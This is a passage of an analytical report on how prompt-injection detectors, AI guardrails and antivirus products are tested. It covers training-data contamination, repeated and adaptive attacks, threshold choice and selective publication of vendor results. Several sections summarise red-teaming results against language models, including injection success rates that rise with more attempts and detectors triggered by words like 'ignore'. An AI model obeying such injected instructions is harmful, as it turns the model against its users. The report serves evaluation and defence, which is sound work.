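Overlap checks take less work but can miss a lot. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that its guardrail's training data shares no ten-word sequence with its test sets, which rules out long verbatim copies but not paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a more informative check, in which the developers removed training examples involving tools that closely resembled those in the tests, retrained the guardrail and found no systematic drop in performance. *When Is Benchmark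 Contamination Detectable?* (2026) tests audits by planting exact, paraphrased and shuffled copies of test items in a model's training data. Without a similar trial, an auditor cannot tell whether a clean result means there was no overlap or that the search missed it.

Mozilla.ai publishes software for running many different guardrails. Its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes a registry in which each result is listed with its source and can be marked as contaminated. The example entry is an F1 of 0.91 for deepset's detector on deepset's own dataset, with a note that the detector was trained on it. The registry also does not rank two scores together unless they share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold rule and test software. Under this rule, GuardNet's tuned score of 0.71 would not have appeared in the same column as ProtectAI's 0.000.

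A contamination flag does not show how much contamination raised the score, and it relies on makers disclosing their training data. Liu could audit only two of fifteen detectors this way, so a buyer cannot tell whether contamination affected the scores of the other thirteen.

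## Attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the filter. Its detection rate estimates the share of existing attacks that the filter catches, but not the chance of stopping an attacker who can try again or who changes the attack after seeing it fail.

A product's score on a fixed set of files can rise while its protection against new attacks stays the same. In *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples*, AV-Comparatives sent antivirus makers the files their products had missed and checked again 100 days later. Many of the products then detected every file in the old test set. This shows that the makers had processed the files, but it is no evidence that their products detect malware written since.

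### Repeated attempts

If a filter misses 3% of attacks, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of getting at least one through. With 200 attempts, the chance is 99.8%. The same formula linked a laptop owner's risk of infection to the number of threats they met, but an attacker can choose the number of attempts.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Many filters give the same verdict on the same item every time, so an attacker who resends one message 50 times still has only a 3% chance of getting it through. If the attacker sends 50 variations on one idea, the chance that at least one gets through is probably between 3% and 78%. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 78%.

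Tests of language models, in which an attack succeeds if the model follows the injected instruction, show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against its model Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level by the eighth. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and extra attempts on those mostly failed. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts, because they cannot calculate it reliably from the rate for a single attempt.

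### Malware that changes over the years

Filters also face a slower kind of adaptation, as malware authors keep producing new families whether or not they have studied a particular filter. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on classifiers that label Android apps malicious or benign. They collected 129,728 apps dated from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, their estimate of the share in real use.

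The researchers tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, by ten-fold cross-validation, which mixed apps from 2014, 2015 and 2016 in the training and test data. The F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained the classifiers only on the 2014 apps and tested them on the later ones, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Mixing the years raises the scores because the training data then probably contains at least one member of every malware family in the test data, whereas a filter in real use has to classify families that did not exist when its maker trained it.

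Most of the errors in the time-ordered test were misses. DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 benign ones, although benign apps were nine times as common. Its monthly detection rate averaged about 48%, and MaMaDroid's about 20%.

An unrealistic mix of apps can hide this decay completely. When 90% of both the training and test apps were malicious, the same time-ordered test gave F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96. But a filter that flagged every app in such a test would score 0.95.

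Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. All training items must be older than all test items, the malicious and benign items must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. Without the second condition, a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of bad from good. To summarise performance over N months, they take the area under a plot of the monthly scores:

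AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)] / 2

where f(xₖ) is the score in month k, such as F1, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A filter with a perfect score every month gets 1. Over 24 months, a third classifier, based on deep learning, scored 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although cross-validation had made them look about equal. DREBIN was the better of the two for the first few months, so the choice between them depends on how often the owner can update the filter.

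Updates recovered much of the loss. When the researchers retrained the classifiers every month on all the new apps, correctly labelled, DREBIN's score rose from 0.58 to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68. Labelling only the 1% of apps about which each classifier was least certain raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.46. That meant labelling 709 apps over two years, about nine days' work at the 80 apps a day the researchers quote for an average company. Testing a classifier that nobody updates therefore underestimates how well a maintained product would perform. But an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

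These results don't isolate the effect of attackers' changes, because ordinary apps also changed over the same years. The researchers also left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, though a real filter has to classify those too. Such apps made up about 13% of the collection they drew on.

### Antivirus products frozen in time

Antivirus laboratories have run the same kind of experiment on commercial products. AV-Comparatives did so in 2012 and again for its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), when it froze 12 products on 3 March 2015 and tested them on 1,463 malware samples that first appeared shortly afterwards. As in 2012, products also earned credit for stopping malicious behaviour. Bitdefender protected the computer from 99% of the samples, Microsoft from 53% and ThreatTrack from 47%. Results rarely differ this much between products in the laboratory's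 ordinary tests.

The products had no internet connection, which put those that consult their maker's servers at a disadvantage. AV-Comparatives dismissed this objection as "a marketing excuse", arguing that such servers mostly list known malware and that many companies block the connection anyway. In the laboratory's March 2026 file test, Microsoft and Panda did much better online than offline, so the objection is stronger today.

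*VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) describes a Virus Bulletin test that used four sets of malware, one from each of the three weeks before vendors submitted their products and one from the week after. The difference between the last set and the others indicates how much a product depends on quick updates. Trials mostly showed the expected drop in the final week, though many products unexpectedly did worse on the oldest set than on the set from the week before submission. The overall score was the average of all four weeks, which can hide the drop. A product that detected 95% in each of the first three weeks and 55% in the last would score 85%.

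A filter's detection rate does not always fall quickly. In SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), a May 2015 version of Cylance's antivirus product, run without updates or an internet connection, stopped 43 of 45 threats that appeared 11 to 33 months later. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 85% to 99%, which is too narrow because the threats were five variants each of nine malware families. All nine had featured in well-publicised campaigns, so they may not represent new malware in general. Three later versions of the product gave similar results. Cylance paid for the test and supplied the old versions, but SE Labs found the threats itself. The test can't show whether any of the attackers had tried to get past Cylance's product.

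Frozen tests seem to have become rare. AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists tests from 2009 to 2015. Vendors could decline to take part in these tests, and Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* let them withdraw from frozen tests if their products needed to be online.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Pendlebury and colleagues describe a deliberate attack on a classifier as a worst case of the same drift. Defences for language models can perform far worse against adaptive attacks than in static tests. In 2025, researchers got past 12 recently published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

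*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, compared first attempts with repeated ones on the same 21 scenarios. An automated attacker received the model's responses and could change its approach, while the model treated each round as a new conversation. The attacker succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first attempt and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds, depending on the model. This increase alone does not show that the attacker learned anything, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. To separate learning from repetition, the researchers would also need to give an attacker 15 attempts without feedback.

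Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, contains a clearer comparison. The security company Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results with and without its "probes", a filter that inspects what the model reads and flags likely injections. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning.

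| Model | First attacker, no filter | First attacker, with filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

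Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but without the filter it was the worst of the four models against the stronger attacker. The 2.68% therefore depended as much on the attacker as on the model.

A filter can also look more effective when measured by the share of attempts that succeed than by the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. The filter cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The success rate matters more to a company that could survive occasional breaches, while the scenario count matters more if a single breach could be disastrous.

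### What a test can report

Because the result depends heavily on the attacker, a useful report describes the attacker as well as the filter. It should include the number of attempts allowed, what the attacker knew about the defence, how long they worked, and how success rose with the number of attempts.

Developers differ in how much they publish about repeated attacks. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported attack success at up to 200 attempts. OpenAI and Meta reported no results for repeated attempts, though OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later added separate results for different routes of attack on GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed against attacks made directly through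 chat, but failed more often against those that arrived through tools and outside content.

Readers also need the underlying attack success rates to interpret comparisons between models. Anthropic states in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test. That could describe a very safe model or a vulnerable one, because the success rate against Opus 5 ranged from under 3% to over 90%, depending on the attacker.

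The attacker's knowledge matters even in a test with fixed attacks. Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, which it chose because they worked against several models. Opus 5 followed 0.4% of them on a single attempt, and the attacker's chance of success rose to 3.6% after ten attempts and 4.8% after 15. Anthropic leaves models that contestants had targeted out of the comparison, because models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the 0.4% measures resistance to attacks written for other models.

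Testing time is harder to report well. VentureBeat notes that, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation, more than 400 people spent a total of over 5,000 hours testing the model. That averages about 12 hours each, and the total does not show whether anyone worked on a single defence for weeks.

Public competitions provide many more attempts than a laboratory usually can. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in one competition, and that no model was immune. Immunity is a very strict standard at about 21,000 attempts per model, since even a model that failed only once in 5,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of failing at least once. The attack success rate for each model is therefore more informative than the finding that all of them failed.

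A contest in which nobody succeeds is also hard to interpret. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge with 6,000 failed attempts and still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but that limit would not apply to the different attempts a more capable attacker would make.

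### How much adaptation to expect

Many real attackers are unsophisticated. Spammers and malware distributors often send the same thing to everyone, so a static test with recent samples may show fairly accurately how well a filter stops them. Anthropic argues that the attackers in its coding and computer-use tests had unusual advantages because they could practise on the exact scenarios and try repeatedly without anyone noticing. This is plausible for a filter that runs only on its maker's servers, although Anthropic offers no measurements of real attackers. It is less convincing for a detector that anyone can download, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, because its maker cannot see what people try on their own computers. Not every attacker needs the skill to find a weakness, and as Anthropic points out, someone who finds one working email can send it to a thousand inboxes.

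Another reply is that a filter is only one layer of protection. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* notes that an antivirus product with a lower static detection rate may protect users equally well through its other features. Anthropic's browser tests support the idea. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but none did when the probes and a second filter, which blocks dangerous actions, were both active. However, the attackers had developed those attacks against an older model, so they had not adapted to either filter.

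Layers help most when they miss different attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Anthropic's coding results suggest some overlap between the attacks that the models and the probes miss. With the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attacks by 80% on Opus 5 but only 19% on Sonnet 5. Attacks good enough to work on Sonnet 5 may also be better at getting past the probes, or the probes may work less well with that model.

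Adaptive tests are also expensive and hard to compare. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with one attacker can miss many weaknesses. The ranking of the defending models also varied greatly between scenarios, with an agreement score (Kendall's W) of 0.21, where 1 means the same ranking every time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

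The product named in a test may not be the one that handled most of the requests. In Gray Swan's first coding test, Anthropic's safety classifiers passed 95% of the answered requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 9.26% figure therefore reflects what a customer would experience, but it is weak evidence about Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

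Static tests remain the cheaper way to compare many products on equal terms and to check that an update has not made a filter worse. A buyer who expects determined attackers would do best to use a static score as a minimum requirement, then run an adaptive test of the complete system for the few products that meet it.

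## Thresholds, settings and special test versions

Two testers can run the same filter on the same corpus and publish very different detection rates, because the rate depends on the threshold at which the filter flags an item. Other settings also affect the rate. In 2015, antivirus laboratories withdrew one vendor's certifications because the vendor had submitted products that ran a different detection engine from the one most of its customers used.

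### One detector, several detection rates

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt-injection benchmark and a detector for use where attacks are rare. The benign items include chat messages and requests from applications, which combine a developer's instructions with outside text. Attacks appear only in application requests, because people chatting with a model have little reason to attack themselves. The researchers trained the detector on one part of the benchmark and tested it on about 24,000 items from other datasets.

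The table shows the detector at four thresholds. The last three columns assume 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 12 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 35 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 52 | 50 | 49% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 94.8% detection rate, while a customer who could not tolerate 999 false alarms might run the same detector at a setting that catches 65.3% of attacks. Moving from the 1% setting to the 0.1% setting avoids about 900 false alarms but misses about 30 more attacks. The 1% setting is therefore better if a missed attack does more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm.

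The rates at the strictest settings are uncertain because a false positive rate of 0.05% on 24,000 items means at most 12 false alarms. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the test items, so the false positive rates were almost bound to match their targets. They acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data.

Some detectors have thresholds that are hard to set. At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the benign items. Raising the threshold to 0.999 reduced these rates only to 17.0% and 1.8%. Jacob and colleagues had to raise it to 0.99988 to get close to a 1% false positive rate, which reduced the detection rate to 12.8%. A customer could not choose that setting if the control panel accepted only two decimal places.

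Meta had reported a detection rate of 71.4% at the same false positive rate, so the threshold does not explain why Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. They used different attacks and counted only the detector's "injection" label, whereas Meta recommends counting both labels.

### What AUC hides

Meta reported a high AUC for its Prompt Guard detector but a low detection rate at 1% false positives. A detector could even catch no attacks at false positive rates up to 1%, and all of them at higher rates, and still have an AUC of 0.99. The table compares the two measures for detectors in the PromptShield test. The first five are versions of the researchers' own detector, built on different language models.

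| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
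| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| ProtectAI version 2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

FLAN-T5-small has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches far fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate. FLAN-T5-base has a slightly lower AUC than DeBERTa but catches far more attacks at that rate. The PromptShield detectors outperform the others partly because their training data used the same attack templates as the test, with different wording.

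*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports a similar result for one detector, which had an average AUC of 0.98 on familiar data but caught only 55% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. However, each test set had only 40 benign prompts, so one false alarm would be a rate of 2.5%. The 55% therefore depends heavily on the highest-scoring benign prompt in each set. A tester needs 10,000 benign items to see about ten false alarms at a rate of 0.1%.

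### One threshold for all data

A tester with several datasets can choose the best threshold for each one, which inflates the results. A filter in real use receives unlabelled traffic from many sources, so nobody can pick the threshold that suits each item. It is stricter to choose one threshold on separate data and keep it for every test.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for version 2 of ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 so that each detector flagged 1% of the benign prompts in the deepset collection. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other data, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the dataset. The thresholds are rough, since 1% of deepset's 399 benign prompts is only four.

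Adjusting the thresholds would have recovered few of the missed attacks. These attacks scored about 0.01 or lower on average for every detector and dataset with enough misses to measure, so at most about 2% of them can have scored above 0.5.

A threshold can also fail on benign text that is longer or shorter than the text used to set it. *PIShield* (2025), which introduces a competing detector, reports extremely high false positive rates for three earlier detectors on long documents.

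### Gate AI's attempt at a stricter self-evaluation

Constellation Network, which makes the detector Gate, published the preprint *Gate AI* in May 2026. *Gate AI* criticises vendors for tuning thresholds to each dataset and not disclosing them. It tests Gate on 12,111 prompts, about 73% of them attacks, from 16 public benchmarks, using five-fold cross-validation and one threshold for all the data.

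At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.0%. At a looser one, it caught 98.9% with a false positive rate of 4.2%. Publishing both pairs is more informative than the single percentage many vendors offer. Using one threshold for all benchmarks also exposes weak spots, with F1 scores as low as 74.6% on ilion-bench, a set of role-play prompts, and 80.2% on BIPIA. Resetting the threshold for those two benchmarks raised the scores to 83.6% and 91.9%. A vendor that tuned the threshold for each benchmark could have published only the higher figures.

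When a rival has a published false positive rate on a benchmark, the Gate paper resets Gate's threshold to match that rate before comparing detection. This is a sound idea, but the paper chooses the threshold on the same items it then scores, which it admits slightly inflates the result. In the comparison with the best rivals, it also prints a matched result only where resetting the threshold improves Gate's score. On deepset, for example, the strongest rival has an F1 of 88.0%, but the matched comparison is with Vigil, at 61.5%.

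Only two benchmarks allow a matched comparison between Gate and Lakera Guard. Gate scores 88.7% to Lakera Guard's 82.3% on deepset, and 83.9% to 80.9% on ilion-bench. The ilion-bench comparison is at a false positive rate of 29.5%, which few customers would accept.

The preprint is inconsistent about how the authors chose the main threshold. One passage says they picked it without using the items it was scored on, while another describes a search over the held-out predictions for those items. With one threshold and 12,000 prompts, any resulting bias is probably small.

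Leakage between training and test data could matter more. To check for it, the paper repeats the cross-validation with near-duplicate prompts kept in the same fold, and treats any drop in F1 as a sign of leakage. It does not report the size of the drop, and it acknowledges that the check would miss paraphrases. Even without duplicates, Gate was trained on other prompts from every benchmark in the main test, an advantage its rivals may not have had. Fomin's results suggest that this can raise scores considerably. The paper also includes tests that held out whole datasets, but the headline figures do not come from those.

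The company discloses several limits, including that the model customers use was trained further on internal data and may score differently. But it also chose the benchmarks, which of its rivals' published results to use, and the rules for displaying comparisons. An outside tester could use the same method without having a stake in the outcome.

### NotInject and false alarms on suspicious words

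Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, suspected that detectors react to single words such as "ignore" instead of the meaning of a prompt. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts to find words typical of attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then filtered the list. The model also wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one to three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

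The resulting test set, NotInject, contains no attacks, so a filter that never flags anything gets a perfect score. The table therefore also shows each detector's detection rate on attacks from two other benchmarks, PINT and BIPIA.

| Detector | False positive rate on NotInject | Detection rate on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
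| ProtectAI version 2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard flagged 336 of the 339 prompts, but only 2.9% of the benign items in the PromptShield test. Llama Guard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the attacks. It screens for harmful content in general, so its low detection rate for injections is unsurprising.

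InjecGuard, since renamed PIGuard, is Li and Liu's own detector. To reduce its false alarms, they tested it on each word fragment in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those fragments and retrained the detector. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and its detection rate rose slightly. Li and Liu stress that they did not train on NotInject. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of prompts, using one, two or three chosen words in each, so the improvement may not carry over to prompts that people write. Shire and Kim later ran into this problem when they added benign examples to their own detector's training data.

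Newer models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. These models also screen for general unsafe content, so their low rates do not show that they can detect injections. Gate's false-alarm rate was 2.7%, but it had trained on other NotInject prompts.

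Difficult benign prompts can also make a detector useless at a low false positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* combined NotInject's benign prompts with 339 attacks and tested LLM Guard, running ProtectAI's model, on the combined set. It caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and one at 5%. On a more conventional injection benchmark, it had the highest detection rate of the detectors compared at both false positive rates. A vendor could therefore report a good or a terrible detection rate at the same false positive rate by choosing different benign prompts.

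### The 2015 antivirus sanctions

Antivirus laboratories usually test products with their default settings because most users never change them. The results are relevant to customers only if the vendor submits the product with the same defaults that customers receive.

In April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of breaking this condition. Its product had four detection engines. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the laboratories' joint statement, which says that every version Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports that, as far as the laboratories could determine, customers in Qihoo's main markets received the opposite settings. The laboratories said the customers' settings would give considerably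 less protection and probably more false alarms. They withdrew the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

Qihoo denied manipulation, saying that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it, according to He Yini (2015), in *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations*. It said it left the outside engine off for the public because most users had less powerful devices. It also argued that the tests reflected Western habits and counted some legitimate Chinese add-ons as malware, and said that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign laboratories. It then left the tests, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. If Qihoo did declare the configuration, the charge of deception is weaker, but the scores still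 came from a configuration that most of its customers were not running.

AV-TEST later tested another Qihoo product, Total Security, with both kinds of setting. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* lists its October 2017 protection scores as one point out of six with the default engine and four with engines from Avira and Bitdefender added. The default version blocked 96.8% of new threats in September and 91.7% in October, against an industry average of 99.0%, according to AV-TEST's *Total Security (Default Engine) 9.2* (2017). The product scored 5.5 out of six for speed with either setting. This gives little support to Qihoo's explanation about computing power, although many customers may have had slower machines than the laboratory. Because the test took place more than two years after the dispute, it does not show how much the choice of setting had raised Qihoo's 2015 scores.

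Qihoo had accused its rivals Baidu and Tencent of submitting special versions too. The laboratories found unusual settings in both companies' products but no evidence that these gave an advantage, and they accepted the companies' explanations. Days later, however, AV-TEST accused Tencent of tuning its product to the laboratory's speed test. AV-TEST's chief executive told iTnews that a sudden improvement had prompted the investigation. Tencent's scanner identified the test programs by name and skipped them, and its list of names changed from month to month along with the test. When the laboratory renamed the programs, the product became much slower.

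Tencent called the accusation ungrounded and said it would take legal action. In *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He Yini, 2015), a manager said that the company had submitted exactly the product it offered to users, and that a large gain in speed was worth a minimal loss of security. The laboratories agreed that the public versions contained the same optimisations. But the match between versions does not explain why the list kept changing to match AV-TEST's programs. The case shows that comparing the submitted product with the public one is not enough to detect tuning to a test.

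The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) says all three laboratories withdrew Tencent's awards for the year, but Tencent's manager said AV-Comparatives had left the company's awards in place.

### Tuned settings and cloud services

Default settings are less representative when customers normally adjust the product, as the tests of web application firewalls showed. According to *Gate AI*, for example, Lakera's advertised false positive rate depends on calibration that the company does for each customer during setup. A customer who skips that step can't count on the same rate, and a test at default settings may underrate the product for customers who complete it.

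Cloud services are harder to check than installed programs. A laboratory can download the public version of an antivirus program and keep a copy, but the maker of a cloud filter can replace its model or change its threshold without telling anyone. Published scores can therefore become outdated while the product's name stays the same. For example, *Gate AI* compares Gate in 2026 with a Lakera Guard result on deepset that Palit and Woods measured in August 2024.

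A buyer can detect such changes by sending the same set of prompts to the service every month from an ordinary customer account. If the service normally gives the same prompt the same score, a shift in many scores suggests the maker has changed something. The buyer then needs fresh, labelled prompts to find out whether the maker has improved the filter or only changed its threshold.

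## Who pays, who gets access and what is published

A laboratory can use fair data and a sensible threshold, measure everything accurately, and still mislead buyers if its results are published only when they please a vendor. Vendors influence what becomes public by ordering tests, paying fees, refusing access and choosing which figures to advertise.

### How selective publication raises scores

Suppose many products all have a true score of 95%, and laboratories measure each one with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly the sampling error of a test with 120 attacks. If vendors release only results above 96%, they publish about 31% of the results, and those average 97.3%. A buyer who believes that average expects 2.7 misses per 100 attacks, when the true average is five.

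If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the average published score is

μ + σ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − μ) / σ

Here μ is the true score, σ is the standard deviation and c is the cutoff for publication. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve above z, which is the share of results that vendors release. With z = 0.5, the formula gives 95 + 2 × 0.352 / 0.309, or 97.3.

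Bigger tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. With about 1,900 attacks, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points, only 2% of results pass the cutoff, and those average 96.2%. Real products also differ in quality, so a high published score is still some evidence of a good product. To correct the score, a reader would need to know how many results were not published. Five published scores near 97% are convincing if laboratories ran only five tests, but much less so if they ran 16.

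### Commissioned tests

F5 commissioned SecureIQLab's 2026 test of its AI Guardrails detector. F5 says the laboratory designed and ran the test alone, but F5 chose the product and decided what to put on its own website. The page gives scores for five of the ten attack categories, from 95.7% for unsafe outputs to 99.7% for harmful content and bias, and offers a report for download. It omits the results for the other five categories. It also rounds 19,679 test cases up to "20K+", which slightly overstates the total.

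Nothing suggests that F5 suppressed an earlier, worse result. But it would have had little reason to build a web page around a score of 70%, so buyers were more likely to see a high score than a low one. A laboratory can measure neutrally while its client decides whether to publish the result, and advertising tends to blur this distinction. Maddison, in *Independent tests reveal F5 provides strong protection*, writes for F5 that SecureIQLab's methodology aims to provide "100% vendor-neutral" data on web application protection. TechTarget's *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026) promotes F5's rise from 19% to 97% on attacks against language models alongside a result from "an independent evaluation".

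Medicine has better evidence on sponsorship. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al.) compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checklists for bias in a study's design did not explain the difference. The size of the effect may not be the same for security filters. Medicine also has public registers of planned trials, which make at least some missing results visible, whereas a security vendor can order a private test of its filter and, if it dislikes the score, never disclose the test.

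### Fees, opt-outs and licence terms

Laboratories that test without a commission still get much of their income from the vendors they test. The Polish laboratory AVLab is unusually open about this. According to AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), a vendor pays nothing if the laboratory includes its product once. Vendors that want continuous testing pay a fee, which also covers detailed technical data, advice on errors and the right to use AVLab's logos and certificates in marketing.

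Like SecureIQLab's badges, these logos appeal most to vendors with high scores, so AVLab earns more when its customers score well. Even so, in 2026 it raised the threshold for its top certificate from 99% to 99.6%.

The rules on withdrawal are a greater concern. Vendors may opt out "after providing feedback" if they give a reason, but the plan doesn't make clear whether the deadline is before or after they receive their first results. If a vendor disputes a missed sample and both sides agree, AVLab may remove the sample, leave the product's results unpublished or publish them under an anonymous name. Buyers cannot tell from the final table whether a product was left out. If low-scoring products are left out more often than others, the published average rises, as in the worked example.

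Some vendors have tried to control publication through their licence terms. In 1999 the magazine Network World compared several firewalls, including Gauntlet, from Network Associates, which also owned McAfee's antivirus business. The company objected, citing a licence clause that barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court found the clause deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it. The ruling applied only to that company's wording under New York law, so it did not make such terms unlawful everywhere.

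A vendor can also refuse access, as most of the proprietary vendors that Palit and Woods approached did. This is easiest with a cloud service, because its maker can close a tester's account. AMTSO encourages vendors to supply their products to any tester and forbids participants to interfere with products that a tester has obtained legally. However, vendors choose whether to become participants, and few do. AMTSO's listing for SE Labs' autumn 2026 tests shows two participants among 21 entries, its listing for MRG Effitas shows two among eight, and its *AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation Advanced In-the-Wild Malware 2026 Test Series* (2026) shows two among 16. The participants in the MRG Effitas and AVLab tests were Avast (in both), Avira and Norton, all brands of Gen Digital.

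### Perfect scores from a test without rankings

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. Since 2019, its ATT&CK Evaluations have tested products that monitor a company's computers and alert its security staff. MITRE announces which attackers it will imitate, then carries out their methods one step at a time and records whether each product raised an alert and how much the alert explained. In the 2025 round, it imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE (2025) says the evaluations "do not rank vendors".

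Vendors have turned the results into scores anyway. SecuritySenses' *CrowdStrike Leads the Way in the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* repeats CrowdStrike's claim of 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Cynet claims that its alerts identified the attacker's exact technique at every step of the initial run, without any change of settings. Sophos advertises 100% detection across all 90 steps, but according to a footnote, the result comes from the "Configuration Change" run.

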